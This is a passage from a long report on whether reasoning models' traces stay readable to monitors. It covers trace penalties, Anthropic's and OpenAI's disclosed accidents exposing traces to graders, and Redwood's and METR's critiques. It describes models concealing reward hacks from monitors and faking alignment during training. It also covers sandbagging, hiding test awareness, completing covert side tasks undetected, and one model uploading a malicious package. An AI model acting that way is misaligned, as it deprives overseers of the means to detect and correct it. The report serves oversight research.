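Kokotajlo values readable traces mainly for research, because they let researchers compare a model's training and the written principles it was given with the reasoning it learned. He imagines a case where the most rewarding strategy violates those principles. In its traces, the model might argue that the violation is ethical after all, or dismiss the principles and pursue reward. It might also plan to violate them only during training, to keep its values from being changed, and follow them again after deployment. These patterns would call for different remedies, but penalizing objectionable reasoning could make them all look alike.

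Korbak and colleagues also describe uses for reasoning traces beyond detecting misbehaviour as it happens. In some experiments, models pretended to have desirable goals, and their traces often showed the pretence even when their actions did not. Traces can also reveal that an evaluation is unsound, for instance because the model memorised the answers or recognised that it was being tested. A developer might try to preserve these uses by leaving a research model's traces alone and penalising only those of the model it releases, but the research would then describe a model that the public does not use.

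OpenAI later explained why traces are informative by comparing them to private human thought. It holds that RL teaches a reasoning model that it can write anything in its trace without punishment. A penalty on traces makes that no longer true, and it may affect passages unrelated to the behaviour the developer wanted to discourage.

### When concealment pays

How strongly a penalty on traces rewards concealment depends on how often honest work succeeds. In the invented example below, cheating always passes the tests, so an admitted hack earns 1 − λ and an unmentioned hack earns 1.

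| Strategy | Average reward, λ = 0.5 | Average reward, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, succeeds 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Honest attempt, succeeds 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Admitted hack | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Unmentioned hack | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, open cheating still earns more than honest work under a penalty λ of 0.5. Honest work earns more than open cheating once λ is above 0.7, but no value of λ makes it earn more than an unmentioned hack. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, a penalty just over 0.05 is enough to make open cheating earn less than honest work. An unmentioned hack still earns the most, but its lead over an honest attempt shrinks from 0.70 to 0.05.

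The size of that lead affects what the model learns. Suppose half the model's attempts are honest, 49% are admitted hacks and 1% are unmentioned hacks, with λ at 0.8. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the average reward is about 0.26. An honest attempt exceeds that by 0.04 on average and an unmentioned hack by 0.74, so each unmentioned hack gets about eighteen times as much reinforcement as an honest attempt. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the average reward is 0.58, which an honest attempt exceeds by 0.37 on average and an unmentioned hack by 0.42. Both kinds of attempt get almost equal reinforcement each time, but honest attempts are fifty times as common.

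Honesty can then be the best strategy outright if the disguise is slightly imperfect. If the monitor still flags one unmentioned hack in ten, such hacks earn 0.92 on average, which is less than 0.95 but far more than 0.30. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise holds that much depends on how easily a model can find an honest way to earn a high reward.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a paper in which Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a general version of this idea. They split the reward into a term for the output and a term for the trace, and before training they classify the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predict that only terms in conflict will reduce monitorability, and such terms did reduce it in their experiments. In the example above, the terms conflict sharply when honest work rarely succeeds, because the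 output term rewards the hack and the trace term penalises any mention of it. The conflict almost disappears when honest work nearly always succeeds.

This suggests that Mowshowitz's "never" is too strong for easy tasks. But developers also have the least reason to train on easy tasks. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, each earns the average reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. In RL, the model learns most from tasks it sometimes fails, and a penalty on traces is riskier on those tasks.

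### Reasons to break the rule

Mowshowitz expects developers to find the rule hard to follow, because the immediate incentives mostly favour breaking it. Training on a monitor's findings makes a model look better aligned straight away, while much of the long-term harm may fall on other people. Developers also pay for the computation behind every token, which gives them a reason to train for shorter traces. He finds modest shortening less worrying because it does not obviously teach obfuscation, although the rule as he words it would forbid it. He is more concerned about methods that move the reasoning out of the text and into the network.

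Kokotajlo predicts that competition will lead developers in that direction. He expects researchers to find that training with much more RL turns traces into an efficient but alien language, or that models perform better when they reason without words. Companies would then have to give up readable traces, fall behind their competitors or all agree to keep traces readable, and he doubts they would agree. Mowshowitz is less sure that the technology will develop this way. He also thinks readable traces can pay for themselves, since customers would often pay several times as much for a system that was 10% more reliable at an important task.

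He considers users the biggest problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with visible traces, people enjoyed reading them, and he thinks they build trust. But a developer that displays a trace becomes answerable for its contents. An unrestricted trace may include offensive remarks, or dangerous instructions that the model left out of its answer. OpenAI acknowledges that such traces may violate its policies on misuse. Training the model to omit this material would put direct optimization pressure on the trace. Korbak and colleagues noted that visible traces would let users report problems, but also that legal and reputational worries could push developers to make them "look safe". They made no recommendation either way.

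OpenAI proposes leaving the trace alone and having a separate model summarise or sanitise it for users. The developer can then train the summariser to follow its policies as strictly as it likes, because the reasoning model gets no reward for how the summary reads. Mowshowitz suggests two variations that would show users more of the trace. In one, the model first reasons briefly and privately about whether the question and the reasoning it requires are safe to display, and users see the full trace only if they are. In the other, the summariser passes on the whole trace if it is harmless, and otherwise tells users that it is unsafe and shows what it can.

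A summariser protects the trace only if the two models' rewards stay separate. If users rate answers after reading the summary, and the developer trains the reasoning model on those ratings, reasoning that produces pleasant summaries will receive higher rewards. A summary may also omit the passage where the model misunderstood a user's instructions, which the user can see in the full trace.

### Models that leave the plan out

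Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably not optimise against traces, but he worried that people were treating this restraint as a panacea. In a reply that *The Most Forbidden Technique* reproduces, he wrote that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception in the trace, even without training against a monitor. Nora Ammann similarly argued that a model might work out from context that it was in training and hide its scheming for that reason.

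Yudkowsky had anticipated this too, writing in item 31 of his list, published by MIRI, that an AI with strategic awareness can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people inspecting it. A model's need to reason in writing on hard tasks is only a partial defence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

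Mowshowitz accepts the caution. He wants developers to use traces while they remain readable, but to assume that sufficiently capable models will work out that someone is reading them. He thinks a long-term safety plan cannot depend on an AI failing to realise something. Hubinger's point also weakens the case for applying the rule to very capable models. If a trace is no longer informative, developers give up less by training on it, although they would first need to know that it had stopped being informative.

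To study this question, Kokotajlo proposed training a model on outcomes alone, telling it that a monitor was reading its trace, and seeing whether it could do something forbidden, such as hacking out of its environment, without alerting the monitor.

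## Claude models trained with their reasoning exposed by mistake

A developer that wants to keep reasoning traces out of the reward has to know what its graders receive. Large models train on many kinds of task, each with its own reward code, and a programmer can accidentally expose the trace by passing a grader the whole transcript instead of just the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed three episodes of this general kind, one caused by staff confusion and two by faulty code. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic over these episodes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026).

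### Claude Opus 4 and METR's questions

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a draft report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued in the draft that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. One of the three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised traces for containing reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking.

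According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their traces. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, and a misunderstanding among its staff on the subject became clear only through METR's questions. Anthropic also wrote that it had moved away from the practice for the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on traces in future.

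The effect on Opus 4 is hard to judge. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task in its trace. This is good evidence that the pressure had not taught it to keep a complicated secret. METR's objection was about simpler secrets. A model might learn through RL not to mention a misaligned goal, and it might not need written reasoning to act on that goal.

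METR also questioned Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to conceal reward hacking. During training, the hacks Anthropic caught in the model's code declined at the same rate as the mentions of hacking it caught in the traces. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR did not find this clear. There is reason to doubt the argument because both counts include only what Anthropic caught. If the model had switched to hacks that were harder to spot in the code and stopped discussing them, both counts would have fallen. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, mainly because the model's capabilities were limited.

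### Two technical errors

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on reasoning traces. Anthropic had settled on this policy by then, but its code did not always implement it correctly.

The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed a technical error that had exposed traces to the reward signal. Redwood Research says the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks even so few samples could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training is particularly influential.

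A much larger error came to light with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the reward code had been able to see traces in about 8% of the model's RL episodes. The affected episodes came from three areas:

- tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface
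- office work
- a small set of science, technology, engineering and mathematics tasks

The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore had both errors, and Anthropic reported the tiny one in February and the large one two months later. However Anthropic found the smaller error, that method apparently did not reveal the larger one in the same model. Redwood concludes that the larger error went unnoticed for a long time.

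Exposing a trace to the reward code does not always put direct pressure on it. If a program receives the trace but checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the reward is still task(y) and does not depend on what the trace says. The risk is greater when the grader is a language model. A grader asked to judge the model's work may well mark it down for writing that it plans to fake a result, even if nobody told the grader to assess the reasoning. Anthropic says that the code receiving the traces included preference models in some cases. These are trained to predict which of several responses people would favour, and Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to the traces. At least part of the 8% therefore probably involved direct pressure, though the figure is an upper limit on the share of episodes affected in this way.

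Anthropic describes one other exception to its practice. Before RL, it trains a new model to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and for Mythos Preview it selected some of these transcripts using filters that had access to the traces. Those earlier models were trained the same way, and the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood warns that a model affected by the errors could likewise pass on obfuscated reasoning to its successors. Fixing the reward code would not remove what a later model had already learned by imitation.

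### What the exposure did to the models

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Several of Anthropic's tests are relevant to this question.

In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. If the original wording had carried hidden information, the paraphrase should have destroyed it and made the model perform worse. This is good evidence against a private code, at least in mathematics. The test can't show whether the reasoning leaves things out, because a paraphrase of an incomplete trace is also incomplete.

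SHADE-Arena tests omission more directly. Earlier Claude models almost never completed the side task undetected when they wrote long traces, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. On a similar test that Anthropic built to resemble its internal use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its trace and evading a monitor, but that this ability is still low in absolute terms.

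The rise to 3.8% cannot be attributed to the exposure, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and stayed near zero, and Mythos Preview is far more capable in general. Anthropic names Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.5 as affected, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the later model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting an automated monitor's attention. But if Opus 4.6's success with long traces was still near zero, this improvement probably did not come from cleaner traces.

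Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected a test but did not write so in its trace. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on traces to tell whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. But it is weak evidence about the effects of the error, because a model can leave out such suspicions without any pressure on its trace.

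To isolate the effect of the exposure, Anthropic would have to train the same model again with the traces hidden. A reader of Redwood's critique pointed towards an easier comparison based on controllability, which is how often a model succeeds in changing its trace when instructed to. Researchers could measure controllability separately in the three affected areas and in software engineering, where the error did not occur. If it differed between them, and had not in earlier models, that would suggest the exposure mattered. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the exposure didn't matter, because a habit learned on office tasks could spread to programming.

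Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that other effects of Anthropic's training have done more than these accidents to keep reasoning out of Claude's traces.

### Checking what a grader sees

Redwood proposes two checks that might have caught the errors. One is to draw episodes at random and have a person read exactly what the reward function or reward model received. If a fraction f of episodes is exposed, the chance that n independent samples contain none of them is

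(1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 8% and n at 100, the chance of missing the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The inspector would expect to see about eight exposed traces. With f at 0.01%, the chance rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

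A person reading randomly chosen episodes from the whole run for an afternoon would therefore almost certainly have found the larger error, but would have needed to read far too many to expect to find the smaller one. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the inspection on influential stretches of training, such as the end. If, for example, all the exposed episodes in a run fell within its last 1%, a fault affecting 0.01% of the run would affect 1% of that stretch. Reading 299 samples from there would give about the same chance of finding the fault as reading 30,000 from the whole run.

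The arithmetic holds only if the samples represent the whole run and the inspector recognises the fault. The larger error affected only three areas, so a hundred samples of programming tasks would not have revealed it. Redwood adds that a developer may not have a representative sample until it has trained a production model, in which case inspection might protect only later models. To recognise the fault, the inspector must also know that the grader is not supposed to see the trace. Given the misunderstandings over Opus 4, Redwood does not assume that an inspector at Anthropic would have known this.

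The substitution test can run without a human reader. A program takes a finished episode with prompt x, trace z and answer y, replaces z with a different trace z′, leaves everything else alone, and has the grader score both versions. If the reward does not depend on the trace, then

R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)

apart from random variation in the grader. A program can average out that variation by scoring each version several times. If a grader's scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of 0.1, fifty scores for each version give a standard error of 0.02 for the difference between the averages, so a shift of 0.05 would stand out fairly clearly. Because a computer does the work, a developer could test tens of thousands of episodes and have a fair chance of finding a fault as rare as the one in Opus 4.6.

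The substitution test can miss that a grader's scores depend on the trace if the original and its replacement are both harmless, because the grader may react only to admissions of cheating. The developer should therefore include substitutes that a grader is likely to punish, such as a trace that announces a plan to falsify the answer. Inspecting the grader's input reveals the trace whether or not the grader reacted to it, but it can't show whether the exposure changed any rewards, which the substitution test can. A developer that found a fault after training could run the test on saved episodes to estimate how much direct pressure the model had been under.

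### Redwood's charge and Anthropic's risk case

Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6, so that traces could not reach graders again. It suggests, in what it labels as speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, but the sampling arithmetic supports the claim that the larger error would have taken little effort to notice.

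The same kind of lapse could undermine other safety measures. If test scenarios leak into training, a model may learn to recognise tests, and its good results will be weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 mentions a small case of this, in which RL included what Anthropic called a negligible number of examples from a system also used to generate evaluations. Redwood expects such lapses to become more common as developers hand more of their work to AI models, which may miss problems that no automatic check covers.

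Redwood does not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It also concedes that Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview is safe relied little on being able to monitor the model's reasoning traces, so protecting them was not a top priority. Consistent with this, Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that when a topic is missing from the trace, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

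The risk case still depends somewhat on reasoning traces. Anthropic is moderately confident that a consistently misaligned Mythos Preview would have revealed its misalignment during testing, partly because the model is poor at keeping secrets in its trace. Training pressure on traces could make it better at keeping them. The concession therefore seems right about the argument as a whole but a little generous about this part.

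In the risk update that disclosed the larger error, Anthropic had already accepted some of the criticism. It reported mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk for a model of this capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood praised Anthropic's openness but contrasted its record with that of OpenAI, which seemed to have kept reasoning traces out of its reward signal. OpenAI has also disclosed a similar error.

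Anthropic has since used traces to interpret a serious real-world incident. In 2026 its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic noted that the model had repeatedly written in its trace that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic attributed the incident to recklessness and a tendency to disregard or misread such evidence. That interpretation depends partly on the trace being sincere. Redwood had warned that pressure on traces could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. If Mythos 5 learned to reason from the transcripts of affected models, its statements about a simulation are somewhat weaker evidence of what it believed.

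## OpenAI's accidental grading and the test for damage

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally let graders read reasoning traces. The graders were language models that scored attempts during RL, and the models trained on their scores included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, which OpenAI had already released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) describes and assesses OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft of its findings and revised it in response to Redwood's most important criticisms. According to Redwood, OpenAI found the problem after building a system that automatically detects training on traces and running it on past training runs.

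For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task, including the trace). Anthropic's larger error had exposed traces in about 8% of episodes, but neither percentage measures how often the traces influenced a grader's score. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood mostly agrees, but doubts that OpenAI's tests could have detected every kind of serious damage.

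### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace had changed the graders' scores. According to Redwood, graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If the affected graders had regularly lowered scores because of what was in the trace, this comparison should have shown it.

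The other evidence came from OpenAI's monitorability score, which combines a monitor's true positive and true negative rates. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker. Much else changes during a long training run, and another change could have improved monitorability enough to offset some damage caused by the grader.

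The Decoder reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking, when instructed to change its trace in some way, succeeded 0.3% of the time with traces of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A model this poor at controlling its trace would probably struggle to disguise a complicated plan on purpose. It could still have learned through reward to leave something out, because this does not require following instructions about the trace.

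Redwood calls OpenAI's two lines of evidence moderately strong. They rule out a large, easily measured effect, which was a reasonable fear before the investigation.

### A penalty on one kind of remark

A smaller effect could have escaped both measurements. In Redwood's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a power-seeking, misaligned goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader lowers the reward for those trajectories and behaves normally everywhere else. The share of all trajectories that receive the penalty is

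0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.) During training, the model learns to stop mentioning such goals, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

Comparing the graders would probably miss this. Redwood thinks two graders that can't see the reasoning trace might disagree about 3% of the time if their prompts differ, so an additional disagreement in 0.1% or even 1% of cases would be hard to see.

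Comparing average scores would be more sensitive, but only with a very large sample. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the penalty removes the full point, and unrelated noise gives the difference between two scores for the same trajectory a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty would lower the overall average by 0.001. OpenAI would have to score more than 40,000 trajectories with and without their traces for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the penalty were a tenth of a point, OpenAI would need about four million.

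The substitution test from the previous section would be far more efficient, because it can give the grader the kind of trace it might penalize. If OpenAI inserted a misaligned goal into the traces of 25 trajectories, a penalty of a tenth of a point would be five times the standard error.

OpenAI may already know that Redwood's example did not happen. Its staff told the reviewer that they considered it unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood also accepts that people at OpenAI, or models that search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough to notice if 0.1% of the traces mentioned alarming goals. A random sample of about 3,000 affected trajectories would have a 95% chance of including at least one such trace. An automated reader could easily check that many, though the sample would have to come from before the model had learned to stop mentioning those goals. Redwood is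 less sure that anyone would have noticed if milder remarks had disappeared.

Redwood describes a second possibility, in which the grader mostly ignores the trace, but seeing it changes the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood thinks this kind of effect would probably have shown up in the monitorability score if it had been strong enough to do dangerous damage.

### Why a constant score is limited evidence

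A model could stop mentioning its broader aims without lowering its monitorability score, as long as it still wrote down enough for a monitor to detect that a hint had influenced it or that it had subverted an impossible test. When OpenAI's researchers deliberately penalised a model for mentioning certain topics, the score had barely changed, though they suspected the penalty had rarely applied.

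The score is also unreliable when the behaviour it concerns is rare. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a false alarm of this kind in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Late in the training of a frontier model, the score for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, appeared to fall. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, but the drop made it look as if it had begun to hide what it was doing. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, often different from the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at, so the evaluation was penalising the monitor for failing to find sandbagging that had not taken place.

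The cause was sampling noise. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the intervention, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. Even if the intervention has no effect, it will appear to have a positive one on about half the problems by chance. The original method included all of those problems in the score. The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to choose problems on which the apparent effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. It then calculates the score from the other 12, so lucky results in the runs used for selection cannot inflate the score.

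With this correction, the sandbagging evaluation had too few valid problems to report from about step 600 onwards. Guan and colleagues leave out an intervention test if fewer than 10% of its problems show the intended effect, and other tests if they contain fewer than three positive cases. These exclusions are statistically sensible, but they mean the suite can't measure a behaviour that has become rare, and Redwood is worried about rare remarks. The average over the remaining tests could stay constant however those remarks had changed.

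Even if GPT-5.4 Thinking did learn to omit them, Redwood thinks monitoring the trace would probably still make it clear when the model was trying to do something damaging. But developers would lose evidence from traces that a model has bad goals before it acts on them. The model might then be misaligned in subtle ways without anyone knowing, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

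### How much pressure is enough

Whether such a rare penalty could change a model depends on how much training the model went through. OpenAI treats the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive, so Redwood guessed that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens. It also conservatively assumed that the 1.5% applies to all of the RL, not just one stage. The table applies these assumptions to the first example and to a somewhat larger effect that the comparison between graders could not rule out.

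| Trajectories | Share of the run | Tokens, if the run had ten trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the affected grader | 1.5% | 150 billion |
| Score changed by the trace, at 1% of those | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |
| Misaligned goal mentioned, at 0.1% of those | 0.0015% | 150 million |

The middle row is Redwood's rough upper bound of 1.5 billion tokens. The share Redwood misprinted also belongs to this row, which is probably how the error arose. With the correct share, the example about misaligned goals involves 150 million tokens. Redwood says even this tiny part of the run could plausibly involve more RL, on a more capable model, than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. The corrected figure weakens that claim, but many academic experiments are still much smaller.

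The absolute amount matters because the effects of separate updates can add up. Each time the grader penalises a trace for mentioning a misaligned goal, the update makes such mentions slightly less likely. If nothing else in training makes them more likely again, the millions of unrelated trajectories in between do little to reverse the change. A penalty on 1.5 trajectories in 100,000 might never occur in a small experiment. But if trajectories averaged 10,000 tokens, a run of ten trillion tokens would contain a billion of them, and about 15,000 would be penalised.

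To compare weak pressure with the strong pressure used in experiments, Redwood assumes that the effect of pressure is proportional to its size. It measures size as the ratio of the standard deviation of the trace's effect on reward to the standard deviation of the total reward. If the ratio is one in ten thousand, training on a million trajectories changes the traces about as much as training on a hundred in which the trace alone determines the reward. The simplest RL algorithms should behave this way when each update is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but it expects teams training frontier models to know much more about this.

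Some algorithms could make a weak penalty count for more. A common variant divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1, and the eighth earns 0.9 because its trace contains an unwelcome remark. The average is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of

(0.9 − 0.9875) / 0.033 ≈ −2.6

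The result would be almost the same if the eighth attempt had earned 0. So when the other attempts tie, even a tiny penalty has almost the same effect as a large one. Random variation in the grader's scores would reduce this effect by making exact ties less common. OpenAI also may not use such an algorithm.

### Twelve rejected answers

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the closest independent experiment on a rare but consistent penalty, though it does not involve reasoning traces. Yue and Vance trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Twelve of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the model already answered these correctly. Yue and Vance set the grader's verdicts on these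 twelve answers by hand and left its other verdicts unchanged.

Llama-3.1-8B later refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. These test questions had not appeared in training. The model still answered questions about present-day capitals, and in both cases it said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of all test questions, so tracking its general accuracy and refusal rate would not have revealed the change.

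The model was trained for only 120 steps, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of 30,720 answers. Each answer could have at most 32 tokens, so the whole run produced fewer than a million tokens. If the twelve questions came up as often as the others, they accounted for about 490 of the answers.

The model still knew the capitals. In related runs with a strict language model as the grader, Yue and Vance prevented the trained models from saying "I don't know", and the models gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions they had been refusing. Training had taught them to withhold what they knew, much as Redwood fears that a model might keep a misaligned goal and stop mentioning it.

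The study also helps to distinguish Redwood's two examples. Graders sometimes rewarded particular wrong answers, and the models learned to repeat them on the training questions, but only 9% of this effect carried over to new questions. But a grader's bias for or against a whole kind of question carried over strongly, and the models even exaggerated it. One grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with it refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. If training on reasoning traces works similarly, a grader that scores them haphazardly is less dangerous than one that mildly but consistently penalizes a certain kind of remark.

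These figures may not apply directly to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The twelve questions made up 1.6% of the training set, about a thousand times the share of trajectories penalised in Redwood's example. A question about a former state is also easy for a model to recognise, whereas remarks about misaligned goals could come up in many different tasks. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave short answers. Yue and Vance also tried a task involving refusals, but the graders' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect extended to that task.

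Other small interventions can change how a model writes its trace. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that fine-tuning on 240 examples raised average controllability in four reasoning models from 2.9% to 8.8%, though the models learned by imitation rather than from reward.

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. Redwood reports that OpenAI ran several experiments in which varying amounts of RL did not change certain properties of traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident affected in any released model. This comparison is more reliable than an outsider's guess about tokens because OpenAI knows the actual sizes of its training runs. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but points out that RL may change different properties at different speeds, and that OpenAI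 did not test rare mentions of misaligned goals.

### Redwood's verdict and the missing data

Redwood's reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident added about deploying the affected models. The reviewer separately gives a tentative 3% chance that the accident taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning traces.

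An example with invented numbers shows how OpenAI's two tests could lower the total chance of damage without lowering the chance of damage limited to rare remarks. Suppose that before the investigation there was a 12% chance of broad damage, a 3% chance of damage limited to rare remarks, and an 85% chance of no damage. Suppose also that the tests would find nothing 5% of the time if the damage were broad, and 95% of the time in the other two cases. If the tests find nothing, the chance of broad damage falls to 0.7%, but the chance of damage limited to rare remarks rises slightly, to 3.4%. The total chance of damage falls from 15% to about 4%, and most of that is the kind the tests could not detect.

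Trust in OpenAI also affects how reassuring the investigation is. Redwood finds OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable if the missing information would support it. The case is somewhat weaker without the assurances for which OpenAI has not shared the evidence. A reader who suspects OpenAI of publishing only favourable results would find the case "absolutely not convincing".

Redwood asks for the average difference, over several prompts, between the rewards given by graders that see the trace and graders that do not, divided by the standard deviation of reward during training. This would show how much of the reward depended on the trace. The average could still hide a rare penalty unless the sample was very large, but OpenAI could avoid this by reporting the difference separately for traces that contain worrying remarks. Redwood would also like OpenAI to repeat its experiments on dose with properties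 closer to the ones Redwood fears losing, such as occasional mentions of misaligned tendencies. If a penalty on such mentions had no effect at several times the dose in the accident, much of the remaining concern would go away.

Someone outside OpenAI could check the calculation without the company publishing the size of its training runs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) describes an arrangement that could allow this. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, not the grading accident. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what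 it removed, so if the calculation were checked this way, outsiders would still have to take part of the finding on trust.

OpenAI's automated detector may prevent a repeat of this accident. But Redwood thinks activists and company staff would be making a mistake if they focused too much on keeping traces away from graders. Redwood finds it very plausible that training on earlier models' outputs, or spillover from rewards for answers, affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Control runs by Anwar and colleagues make that concern credible, since monitors lost accuracy even though the reward ignored the trace.

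## Training on answers alone and its effect on reasoning

A developer could follow Mowshowitz's rule by keeping every trace away from every grader and still end up with traces that reveal less. Brendan Long (2025) raised this problem in *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?*, two months after the rule appeared. He expected training on the answer to shape the trace too, because the same network writes both.

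Long looked for signs of this by telling Claude how to think. He expected that if training had shaped the trace only to produce correct answers, Claude would ignore instructions that made its reasoning worse. When he asked it to think in Spanish while adding two numbers, it did. He then told it to think only about cute animals while working out 9 − (4 × (2 + 3 − 6 ÷ 2) + 1) × 3, and it drifted back to arithmetic and got the right answer, −18. When he limited it to a single animal fact, it obeyed and gave the wrong answer, −32.

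This is weak evidence, because Long prompted finished models rather than training any. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions before RL begins, so it could have learned to follow them in its trace at that stage. Long later wrote that his results probably came mostly from models whose developers had accidentally trained on their traces. That fits Anthropic's admission about Claude Sonnet 3.7, its reasoning model at the time. When Long tried the Spanish instruction on Qwen3-4B, the model did the sum in English and then repeated it in Spanish.

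Most reasoning models are worse at this than Claude was. Nishimura-Gasparian reports that they routinely fail when asked to leave a given word out of their traces or to end them with a given phrase. They could easily do both in an answer, so habits learned for answers carry over only partly to traces.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the trace

Suppose the reward is the task score minus a penalty for something unwanted in the answer. The trace does not appear in this formula. But the update for each attempt, which the first section gave as a single expression, has two parts:

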